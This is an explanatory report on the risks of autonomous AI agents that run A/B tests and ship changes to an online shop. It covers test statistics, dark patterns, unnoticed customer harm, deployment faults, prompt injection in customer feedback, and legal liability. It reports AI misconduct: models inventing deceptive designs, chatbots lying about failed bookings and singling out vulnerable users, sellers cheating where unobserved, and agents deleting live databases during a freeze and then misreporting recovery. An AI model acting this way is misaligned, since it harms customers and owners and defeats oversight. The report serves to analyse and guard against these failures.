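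*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the real test and uses simulations to reduce the sample it needs. In the simplest method, the simulation predicts only which version will win. An ordinary test divides its 5% error rate equally between false gains and false losses. The new test might allow 3.75% for errors in the predicted direction and 1.25% for errors in the other, which makes a correct prediction easier to confirm.

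If the prediction is right, the example shop would need about 181,000 visitors per version instead of 207,000, so a 21-day test would take about 18 days. But if the simulation always predicts that the agent's changes will win, 3.75% of useless changes will pass as wins instead of 2.5%. If 10% of the agent's ideas are good, the share of apparent wins that are false would rise from 22% to about 30%.

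A second method predicts each person's behaviour. The system averages the predictions for a large number of people, then corrects that average by comparing predictions with actual behaviour in a smaller group. If simulated shoppers buy too often, for example, the correction removes the excess. The better the predictions distinguish one person from another, the fewer real people a test needs. A test could need about half as many if the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour is 0.7, but only about 9% fewer if it is 0.3.

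Benomar and colleagues tested their methods on people's past ratings of films, jokes, music and books. A shop usually has far less information about a first-time visitor than these datasets have about a regular reviewer, so its predictions would probably be worse and the savings smaller.

### What past logs can show

A shop can sometimes estimate the effect of a change from its records without a new test, which researchers call off-policy evaluation. Suppose the shop has spent two weeks showing each visitor one of two headlines at random. It now wants to know how many orders per visitor it would get if it showed the second headline to phone users and the first to everyone else. About half of the past visitors saw the headline that the new rule would have given them. The shop can count their orders, double the total, and divide by the number of all visitors.

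This method, called inverse probability weighting, counts each relevant visitor as 1 divided by their probability of seeing that headline. If the shop had shown the second headline to only 1% of visitors, each of those visitors would count as 100 people, and a few chance orders could badly distort the estimate.

*GrowthHacker* (Wu, Herlihy and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives. In the direct method, the shop trains a model on its logs to predict what each visitor would do, then averages the predictions. The estimates are steadier, but they are wrong if the model is wrong. The doubly robust method starts with the model's predictions and uses weighted data to correct their errors. It avoids systematic error if either the model or the recorded probabilities are right.

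All three methods work best when past visitors have seen the options being compared. If nobody has seen a page, the only estimate available is the model's guess. Off-policy evaluation is therefore more useful for deciding who should see an existing headline than for judging a page that the agent has just written.

Wu and colleagues also let AI agents rewrite the code that produces these estimates. On public datasets, their own two-agent system improved the results in 78% of cases, with a median gain of 4.4% in those cases. Rewriting an estimator until its score improves is another search, so a shop would need to check the final version against a live test result the agent hadn't seen.

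## Do better numbers mean better service to customers?

An A/B test can have plenty of visitors, a proper stopping rule and an exactly defined metric and still lead a shop to treat its customers worse, because it measures only the chosen metric. If that metric can rise while customers lose out, better statistics only give the agent greater statistical confidence in a change that harms them.

### Worse search results, higher revenue

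A bug in an experiment once caused the search engine Bing to show some users very poor results. Two of the organisation's key metrics went up, distinct queries per user by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30% (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments: Five Puzzling Outcomes Explained*).

People who don't find what they want search again, which explains the extra queries. And when the ordinary results are bad, the advertisements look more useful by comparison, so people click on them more often. It helps to split the first metric in two:

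queries per user = queries per session × sessions per user

A session is one visit to the search engine. If the results get better, people need fewer queries per session, and over the following months they should come back for more sessions. The bug raised queries per session. Sessions per user would fall only as people gave up on Bing, which takes longer than most experiments last. Sessions per user became Bing's main metric, according to HackerNoon's *An interview with Ronny Kohavi on trustworthy experiments*.

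A site agent told to maximise revenue per user would have shipped the bug. The revenue gain was real, so repeating the test would only have confirmed it.

Amazon had a similar problem with pop-up advertisements. The blogger glinden (2012), who worked there, recalls that the ads won A/B tests and stayed on the site for months. Staff could remove them only after showing that the ads reduced customers' long-term satisfaction and Amazon's revenue.

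### The price on the last page

In both of those cases the change eventually hurt the company too, so the company had a reason to reverse it. A change that harms only customers can last much longer.

StubHub, a ticket resale website, used to show prices that included its fees of about 15% of the ticket price. In 2015 it ran a ten-day experiment on several million users. One group saw the full price from the start, and the other saw the fees only at checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) reports that showing the fees upfront led people to buy fewer and cheaper tickets. Users who saw the fees only at checkout spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to buy, which implies that their average purchase was about 6% larger.

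Click records showed that hidden fees made it hard to compare prices. The effect lasted beyond the first purchase and applied even to experienced users, so customers didn't simply learn to expect the fees.

The extra spending is poor evidence of what StubHub's customers wanted. The groups differed only in when they learned the total price, and those who knew it while choosing spent less. StubHub could reply that everyone saw the total before paying and that people who spent more got better seats. Some of those people may well have been happy with what they bought.

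Suppose the example shop's agent moves the delivery charge to the last page and customers react as StubHub's did. This is only an illustration, since a shop isn't a ticket exchange. Orders would rise from 600 to 684 a day, and revenue from $36,000 to about $43,600. A test would need only about 26,000 visitors per version, or three days of traffic, to detect an effect this large. The shop's guardrails are refunds and page errors, and these might not change, because the page works and customers have agreed to the total. The agent would then ship the change unless someone had forbidden changes of this kind.

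In August 2024, nine years after the experiment, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued StubHub over hidden fees and other manipulative designs, according to the website Deceptive Patterns.

### Offers that people accept without wanting them

Hidden fees are one kind of deceptive design, an interface that leads people to choices they wouldn't make if well informed. Luguri and Strahilevitz (*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, 2019) tested several other kinds in what looked like an online survey about privacy. Near the end, the survey offered participants a plan to protect their data and guard against identity theft. Some saw a plain offer, and others saw one with mild or aggressive deceptive designs. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers charged no one and explained the deception afterwards.

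Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results to California's privacy regulator:

| Version of the offer | Accepted | Accepted, if those who left count as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

An agent that measured only acceptances would choose the aggressive version, even after counting the people who left. The gap between the two columns suggests that about 12% of the aggressive group and 4% of the mild group dropped out, so a guardrail on visitors who leave might stop the aggressive version. The mild version does less harm to each person but is more likely to get past the guardrails, and it still more than doubled acceptances.

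Complaints may not reveal the problem either. CBS News reported that many of these tactics don't make people noticeably angry. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked best, and Luguri and Strahilevitz found that the design of the offer mattered more than the price. Strahilevitz was also concerned about fairness to less educated Americans.

People may click through a survey less carefully than they shop, so the exact percentages might differ in a real shop. But StubHub's customers were spending real money, and the effect went in the same direction.

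### Do AI systems produce such designs without being asked?

A test can only choose among the designs an agent proposes. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) had 20 people use ChatGPT to make pages for an invented online shop. They asked for ordinary business results, such as a better chance of selling the product. Every page contained at least one deceptive design, and the average page had five. Only one of ChatGPT's responses gave any warning, according to Fast Company Middle East. A follow-up with models from Anthropic and Google had broadly similar results. Only four participants expressed concern about the designs, which suggests that a busy shop owner might miss them.

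In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) had four language models produce 1,080 parts of shop pages, such as shopping carts, search boxes and membership forms. People trained in interaction design examined each part and found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of them, and two or more in 30.6%.

Deceptive designs were much more common in some parts than in others. They appeared in all 72 banners for current deals and 95.8% of membership sign-up forms, but only 5.6% of search panels. Some membership cancellation pages let customers pause their membership but not cancel it, and some shopping carts had no way to remove an item.

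The instructions also affected how often the parts contained a deceptive design. The rate was 52.5% with no stated priority and 68.3% with a list of nine business goals, including a higher conversion rate and fewer abandoned carts. A shop would naturally give a site agent these goals. A list of principles for usable design lowered the rate from 52.5% to 46.7%, but that difference could be due to chance.

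Chen and colleagues then tried to reduce the problem with better instructions, using two of the models and six kinds of page part. The most successful instructions listed human values such as privacy, informed consent and autonomy. With them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 11 deceptive parts out of 36, down from 22. DeepSeek-V3 produced 17 out of 36 with or without them. The differences between instructions weren't statistically significant.

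These rates depend on a broad definition of deception. About a fifth of the deceptive elements were colours chosen to influence people, such as a red button meant to create urgency, and many people wouldn't call that deception. The researchers also asked each model to explain its design and counted intentions that appeared only in the explanation. All four models are well over a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

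AI models seem to need more help to produce more elaborate tricks. Researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to build fake websites for *DECEPTICON* (2025), a test of whether AI agents fall for deceptive designs. They report that the model could build an ordinary site from one request, but needed examples in text and images to produce realistic, working deceptive designs.

An agent that rarely proposes deceptive designs could still ship many of them, even if nobody at the shop intends it, because it ships whatever sells better in tests. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of its proposals are deceptive and that 30% of those win, compared with 10% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 30 deceptive ones and 90 honest ones win, so a quarter of what the agent ships is deceptive. If it then draws on its past wins for new ideas, that share will probably grow.

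### The ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. People had made the final decision to release it, and the metrics they had seen were good.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but users can also prefer replies that agree with them. Several changes in the update had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

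The update did well in most of OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose, and it followed the evaluation and A/B test results rather than the testers' impressions.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, reinforcing their doubts and anger, and encouraging impulsive decisions. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

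The A/B test had measured whether people liked the replies, and they did. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for a rash decision may well give a thumbs-up, because any harm comes later and outside the conversation. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to approve updates measured flattery. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

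Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems like ChatGPT's flattery even when the A/B results look good. A site agent that ships whichever version wins its A/B test has no testers who could object. A small shop would probably also take longer than OpenAI to notice a problem, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and its flattery was easy to see.

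### Treating some customers differently

An average can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Simulated users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

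In another setting, users discussed personal problems with a chatbot, and some gave it high ratings when it encouraged harmful habits such as drug use. When these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Training rewarded this because the highest total score came from giving each kind of user the answers they would rate highly.

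Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot began to talk people out of their trips, for example by bringing up the weather at the destination.

The experiment used simulated users and models that are small by current standards, so it shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often that happens with real customers. A site agent could have the same effect without retraining a model. If it can show different pages to different visitors and keeps whatever sells, it could learn that a countdown timer works on a particular 2% of them, which would be 400 people a day in the example shop.

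More recent work suggests that a single sentence of instructions can be enough to make a model give customers worse advice. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. In one scenario, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. One model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline gave it hidden instructions to promote the voucher, the model recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as a reason.

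The researchers recorded which of two options each model recommended by itself, then made the other option the company's goal. They also paired each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite, for example that money was no problem. Of the 15 models, 14 promoted the company's choice, and 12 used the customer's distress or money troubles to do it. Among the nine open-source models, the share of replies promoting the company's choice rose from 13.9% without a goal to 54.1% with one. The exception among the 15 was GPT-6.1-sol, which promoted the company's choice in at most 2.1% of replies, so which model a shop uses could matter a great deal.

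Checking the conversations afterwards is difficult. Language models that judged whether a reply exploited the customer's situation were right at most 62% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained for the purpose reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training data.

### When sellers compete

Competition gives sellers a further reason to stretch the truth, because an honest description may lose to an exaggerated one. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. Simulated customers compared two pitches for each product, and the models learned from the pitches the customers preferred. After training, one model's pitch for a Garmin watch case advertised soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

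El and Zou's headline result pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different ways of training the same model, Llama. With the first kind of training, the model won 56.3% of comparisons against its untrained version, which is 6.3 points above an even split, and deceptive pitches rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came with the second kind, after which the model won 55.9%.

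The absolute numbers are also small. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose 14.0%, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. If each figure comes from one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, chance could easily explain the difference. For the other model, Qwen, the share rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its sales barely increased.

The result for real people is firmer. They preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck. This doesn't show that false claims caused the preference, because the descriptions may also have been better written. But a customer comparing two descriptions can't tell which is true, so sales alone don't reward accuracy.

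Later studies mostly report similar results. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models that began to misbehave when researchers trained them only to persuade, without telling them to do anything wrong, and reports that safeguards can reduce this. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception by bargaining agents in a study that included training them for financial gain. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) examines instructions instead of training. It covers 3,600 trials in invented companies and warns that telling a model to pursue profit can make it more permissive.

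In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), AI sellers found weaknesses in the reputation system without being told to look for them, and cheated mostly where they were least likely to be caught. Outside enforcement changed how the agents reasoned about what to do, even under economic pressure. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) considers the same idea from the position of a marketplace operator, which can change what sellers gain from lying even if it can't change their models.

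All of this evidence comes from simulations or invented scenarios. Nobody appears to have published a study of a real site agent that counts how many of the changes it shipped were deceptive.

### What guardrails and long tests can catch

People who run experiments have known about these problems for years and have several ways to address them. One is to use guardrails, which can separate a good gain from a bad one. Kohavi recounts in the 2020 textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that when Bing tested longer headlines, the 12% rise in revenue was suspicious enough to set off an automatic alarm. Such an alarm usually means a fault, such as billing twice, but this gain was genuine. It lasted in repeated tests without significantly hurting the main measures of users' experience.

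The shop's agent could likewise stop and call the owner whenever a test shows an implausibly large gain. This check should catch a 21% rise from moving the delivery charge, but it would miss a deceptive change that adds 2%.

To detect slow harm, the shop can use a holdout, a group of visitors who stay on the old version for a long time. In an invented example, 0.9% of visitors buy and then buy again within six months, and a year of the agent's changes reduces this by a twentieth, to 0.855%. If the shop keeps 5% of its traffic, or 1,000 visitors a day, on the old site, the holdout needs about 370,000 visitors to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Reaching that number takes about a year, and the shop then has to wait another six months to see whether the last of them return, while the other 95% of visitors get the new site.

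The comparison has to include everyone who visited, not just those who bought, because hiding the delivery charge brings in extra buyers who were less keen to begin with. They may return less often than other customers even if the change has put nobody off. A holdout can show that the agent's changes did harm as a whole, but finding the one responsible requires more tests.

A better goal also helps. Sessions per user would have moved in the right direction in Bing's case, and an owner can include repeat purchases in the agent's goal. But long-term metrics can improve when a site treats customers badly. A membership page with no cancel button raises retention, and a holdout would show that gain continuing month after month. YouTube's agent added active engagement to its definition of success, but people can actively engage with something they later regret.

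### Harm that the data don't show

The shop's policy allows the refund rate to rise by up to 0.5 percentage points. Suppose a pre-ticked box adds an unwanted extra to 2% of orders, and one in five of those customers asks for a refund (these numbers are also invented). The refund rate rises by 0.4 points, so the agent keeps the box. Twelve customers a day, or nearly 4,400 a year, pay for something they didn't choose, and most of them never contact the shop.

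A tighter limit would stop many harmless changes, because with 4,200 orders in each group after two weeks, random variation alone often moves the refund rate by half a point. Looking separately at older customers, first-time visitors or people on cheap phones would reveal some harm that falls mainly on one group, but the results for smaller groups are noisier, and the owner has to think of the right group in advance.

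A test can also miss damage to the shop's reputation that spreads by word of mouth. If customers in the variant group tell their friends that the shop hides its charges, some of those friends will stay away. Those friends would have been split between both groups, so traffic falls equally in each, and neither the test nor a holdout shows a difference.

Some harms affect customers but not the shop. Two thirds of the membership forms in Chen and colleagues' study collected personal details without a privacy policy explaining how the business would use them. If a customer's address later ends up with advertisers, the shop's sales records won't change. The score that A/B Agent uses doesn't account for this harm, because its λ can only multiply losses that someone has measured.

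One way to find hidden harm is to ask customers. Strahilevitz's survey asked people how free they had felt to refuse the offer. A shop could ask a random sample of buyers the same question, but it shouldn't rely on general satisfaction ratings. Jiang, Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which AI advisers with a hidden objective multiplied the odds of people choosing the worse option by five to eight. The participants still rated those advisers as helpful. Pleasant service is less likely to sway answers to factual questions, so the day after an order, the shop could ask what the customer paid for delivery and whether they meant to buy the extra, then compare the replies with its records.

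## What can break when changes ship unwatched?

A change can be fair to customers and still break the site. The payment button may stop working, or a price may lose a digit. Programmers cause such faults too, but a site agent can make far more changes than a programmer. If nobody is watching, each fault lasts until an automatic check catches it or a customer complains.

### What a staged release saves

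Suppose one of the agent's changes hides the size menu on some phones, and the example shop's conversion rate halves from 3% to 1.5%. If the agent has shipped the change to everyone and traffic is even through the day, about 833 visitors get the new version in the first hour. They place 12 or 13 orders instead of the usual 25, which costs the shop about $750.

Hourly order counts vary by chance, so monitoring software can't reliably distinguish a fault from a slow hour. If it raises an alarm at 15 orders or fewer, it has about an 80% chance of catching this fault in any given hour. It will also raise a false alarm in about 2% of normal hours, or roughly once every two days.

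A staged release would start with 5% of visitors, or about 42 an hour. It would take 20 hours to collect evidence from the same 833 visitors, and the shop would still lose $750. Staging would therefore save almost nothing on a fault that shows up only in sales, if the software could undo the change as soon as it had enough evidence.

Limiting a release to 5% of traffic saves the most money when the response is slow. If the owner takes two more hours to see the alarm and switch the change off, the delay costs $1,500 at full traffic and $75 at 5%. If there is no alarm and the owner checks the figures only on Mondays, a fault that ships on Tuesday morning runs for six days and costs $108,000 at full traffic or $5,400 at 5%. The $5,400 figure assumes that the system waits for evidence before showing the change to more visitors. If the system expanded the release on a timer, the fault would reach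 every visitor well before Monday.

A staged release also limits the damage from faults that error logs reveal at once. If the payment page crashes, the first failed payment is logged, so the software can detect the fault without data from hundreds of visitors. If the rollback comes half an hour after that first error, another 12 or 13 customers will have failed to pay at full traffic, but probably one or none if only 5% of traffic gets the change.

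A staged release also keeps some visitors on the old page as a control group, which a full release does not. If orders on the old page have dropped too, the change is probably not the cause.

The delay would cost about $1,900 in missed sales if the shorter checkout form's measured gain is real, because the form would stay at 5% for an extra 20 hours.

### Wrong prices and changes that clash

Some faults improve the metric a test is measuring. Suppose a change to the code that totals orders misplaces a decimal point, so that a $60 order costs $6, and the conversion rate triples to 9%. A test with conversion rate as its primary metric would show a large improvement, although revenue per visitor has fallen from $1.80 to $0.54. If the goods cost the shop $40, as in the earlier illustration, it loses $34 on every order. Even if only 5% of traffic gets the change, the shop loses $3,060 a day on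 90 orders.

The shop's policy forbids the agent from changing prices, but here the agent changed only the code that uses them. A whitelist of settings like AgentX's could miss this change. A simple check that every total matches the price list would catch the error before any customer paid.

Other faults appear only when two changes are combined. Suppose one change removes the phone number from the checkout form, and another offers a courier service that needs a phone number. Each works alone, but together they make every courier order fail. If the software shows each change to 5% of visitors, chosen independently, only about 50 visitors a day see both, and they would normally place one or two orders in total. The tests would probably miss the problem, and then both changes would ship to everyone.

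When two experiments would interfere, AgentX gives each its own visitors so that neither distorts the other's results. But this means nobody sees the two changes together until both are live. The number of possible clashes grows quickly, since 20 recent changes form 190 pairs. The shop can catch many of these clashes by having software place a few test orders, covering each delivery and payment method, on the complete new version of the site before every release.

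Clashes between changes also make rollback harder. If the agent wrote a later change assuming the phone number field was gone, restoring the field may break that change. It is often safest to undo recent changes in reverse order, which temporarily removes some good ones.

### When an agent can reach the live data

A staged release limits how many visitors see a new page, but it does not protect them when the agent alters something all visitors share, such as the customer database.

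In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He had spent nine days building an app with the agent, which came from Replit, a company whose tools turn plain-language requests into working software. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, and after eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but he recovered the data himself, as Fortune (2025) reports.

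When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model writes such an explanation after the event. The agent's permissions are much clearer. The app had a single database for both testing and real data, which Lemkin hadn't realised, and the agent could write to it. The freeze existed only as instructions in a conversation, and SaaStr says that Replit offered no way to enforce one.

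Replit's chief executive soon announced separate databases for testing and live use. Under Replit's current published rules, the agent can't modify the live database and can usually read only a copy of it. But when the user publishes an update, the agent's changes to the structure of the test database carry over to the live one, and renaming a column can destroy its contents if the user doesn't confirm the new name. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy of the live system, and waits for approval, so the user still reviews each decision at the step most likely to lose data.

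An agent working in a test environment can still damage the live system. In April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. A staging environment is a private copy of the system for testing. According to Crane, the founder of PocketOS, the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds, with a single command to the hosting company Railway.

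The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page attributes the deletion to an access token, a password that one program uses to send commands to another, with overly broad permissions. The agent was supposed to be working on the test copy, but it had a token that also worked on live data. Railway's design made the mistake worse. A person who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command deleted the data immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that the data was eventually recovered and that Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both kinds of deletion.

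In both cases the agent took a destructive step that nobody had asked for, and people had left it with the access to do so. Better instructions might have made the step less likely, but narrower access would have prevented it. Technical barriers can also fail. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI agents from a security evaluation broke into another company's systems.

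### Amazon's outages and the argument over blame

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a smaller incident in December 2025, an outage that reportedly lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a *Financial Times* report that engineers had let Kiro make changes without oversight. Kiro is the coding tool in AWS's own design for a site agent.

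Amazon replied that the interruption affected one service, a tool customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, meaning someone had set access permissions incorrectly. Gizmodo quotes the company calling it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" and objects that an AI agent made the error, even though a person could have made the same one.

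The two explanations are compatible, since the tool may have chosen a drastic repair that its permissions allowed. The Decoder reports that the AI tools had operator-level access and that no second person had to review their changes. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week in March 2026. In one, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), more than 22,000 users reported problems during an outage that month, and Amazon attributed the outage to a software deployment.

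AI's role in this is disputed. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carries the *Financial Times* account of an internal briefing note, which listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". Roytburg adds that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting the note was for. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's statement doesn't identify the incident, so the six-hour outage may have had nothing to do with AI.

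Amazon says the engineer acted on the AI tool's advice, so having a person make the final decision didn't prevent the fault. Amazon doesn't say what the tool had permission to change. It also concedes that its systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. A staged release is one way to limit that kind of damage.

The *Financial Times* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing such a rule. In internal documents obtained by CNBC and cited by Roytburg, Amazon promises "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site, but that could mean many things other than a senior engineer's approval.

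All of these cases involve coding assistants, and none of the tools was running A/B tests on a shop. The cases also became news because they were dramatic or involved a famous company. They show how such failures happen, but not whether agents break live sites more often than programmers do. Comparing the two would require counting faults per thousand changes for each on similar systems.

### What a rollback can't undo

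Switching off a feature flag brings back the old page within seconds, but it doesn't reverse what happened while the new page was live.

| What went wrong | What a rollback restores | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Broken page layout | The old layout | Lost sales |
| Price too low | The right price | Orders the shop has already accepted |
| Wrong offer in an email | Nothing | Customers who expect the offer |
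| Deleted records | Nothing without a separate copy | Anything newer than the copy |

Even a good backup lacks any data added after it was made. Suppose the example shop copies its database at midnight and the agent deletes the original at noon. Restoring the copy would not recover the orders that arrived in between, about 300 of them, worth $18,000. The payment company's records would show who paid, but perhaps not what they ordered or where to send it.

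One remedy is to delay a command's effect, as Railway does for 48 hours. Similarly, Replit's support staff can recover a removed live database for seven days, after which the loss is permanent. The shop could hold bulk emails for an hour before sending them. But a delay helps only if someone checks in time. If the owner looks only on Monday mornings, a 48-hour limit will already have passed for anything the agent deleted before Saturday morning.

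Backups also need to be somewhere the agent can't reach, or a mistake that destroys the data can destroy the backups too. The owner should practise restoring the site without the agent's help. Lemkin could recover his data, but the agent told him he couldn't, and SaaStr says this nearly prevented the recovery.

How easily a change can be undone is a better guide to how much freedom an agent should have than how big the change looks. For example, a one-line email to every customer can be harder to undo than a complete redesign of the front page.

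### When outsiders write the feedback

The wiki page that misled Amazon's engineer was just out of date. A site agent also reads reviews, support messages and visitor records from outsiders, some of whom may want to influence what it does.

Fake reviews can change the agent's priorities. In the earlier illustration, ten customers wrote in about the returns form and only one about a checkout fault that affected 400 visitors a day. A few dozen fake complaints could push both problems down the list. An A/B test gives some protection, because a change made in response to fake complaints still has to perform better with real customers than the current version. But testing that change uses up one of the few sensitive tests the example shop has enough traffic to run each year. The agent also loses this protection if it ships repairs without a test, as it might for an urgent fault.

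The shop can make this harder by giving more weight to messages from people with an order number and counting many near-identical messages as one. It can also require evidence from a second source. If customers say the checkout is broken, the error logs or the completion rate should usually show it. This rule would be too strict for complaints about misleading pages, which may leave no trace in the sales data, so those should go to a person.

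Automated traffic can distort a test. Programs constantly visit shops, for example to compare prices or build search indexes. Their visits mostly add noise if they behave the same way on both versions, because random assignment spreads the visits evenly. But a program that behaves differently on the two versions biases the result. Suppose 2,000 customers in each group add a product to their cart, and a price-comparison program adds another 100 products on the old page because it can't read the new one. The new page then appears to do nearly 5% worse, although customers like both equally.

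Paid orders are a safer primary metric than clicks or items in carts, because faking them costs money. The shop can also filter out automated visits, as long as it sets the rules before the test and applies them to both groups. If the agent could choose the filter afterwards, it would have another way to search for a favourable result.

A language model may also follow commands hidden in a customer's message, because it receives the message and the owner's instructions in the same form, as text. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A filter like PostHog's will miss some of these messages.

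A stronger defence is to have one model read the messages and a separate agent write the code. The model can't change the site and can return only a few fixed items, such as the page concerned, the type of problem and the number of reports. The agent sees only those items. A hostile message could still make the model report a problem that doesn't exist, but it couldn't pass a command to the agent.

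The separation loses some of the detail that makes written feedback useful, since "the form is tedious" becomes a category and a page name. If the coding agent does need to read the full messages, the shop has to rely on limits outside the model, such as blocking the agent's access to prices and customer records. The shop should also record which messages led to each change, so that if a batch of reviews turns out to be fake, the owner can see which changes to reconsider.

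## Who is answerable, and what does the law require?

A rollback restores the old page, but customers may already have relied on the new one. Suppose the example shop's agent rewrites the returns page to promise refunds for 90 days, when the shop's limit is 30. If the page goes live on a Tuesday morning and the owner first reads it the next Monday, about 3,600 orders will have come in under the wrong promise. The owner never approved it and may feel that the agent, not the shop, made the promise.

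### Can a business disown what its agent published?

Air Canada made a similar argument and lost in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the same website, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to pay.

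Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission." It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the website. The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

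Business Law Today, a legal magazine, points out that this wasn't a court decision. The grounds were also fairly narrow. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required the tribunal to find that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. A shop whose records showed careful checks might have a better defence against a similar claim.

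The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, agrees with the tribunal. Under its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what an AI agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or about $1.3 million for the example shop, which takes about $13.1 million a year. The guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but it indicates what the regulator expects.

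The CMA wants "a human in the loop" who actively checks the agent's decisions. In its worked examples, it says someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's marketing, refunds and replies, and the business should quickly correct the agent's instructions if something is wrong. This is less than the review of every decision that the general wording suggests. Policy-level oversight could probably meet that standard, but unmonitored deployment could not.

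California has barred Air Canada's argument by statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A shop can still argue that the agent's change didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The customer still has to prove the rest of the case.

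The shop's best option may be to recover its losses from its supplier. The European Union (EU) is considering a right to do this in the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that a trader held liable for an unfair online practice could recover from business partners whose conduct contributed to it, including software suppliers. But the customer's claim would still be against the shop, and a small shop may have trouble recovering anything from a large software company, or from a new one with no money.

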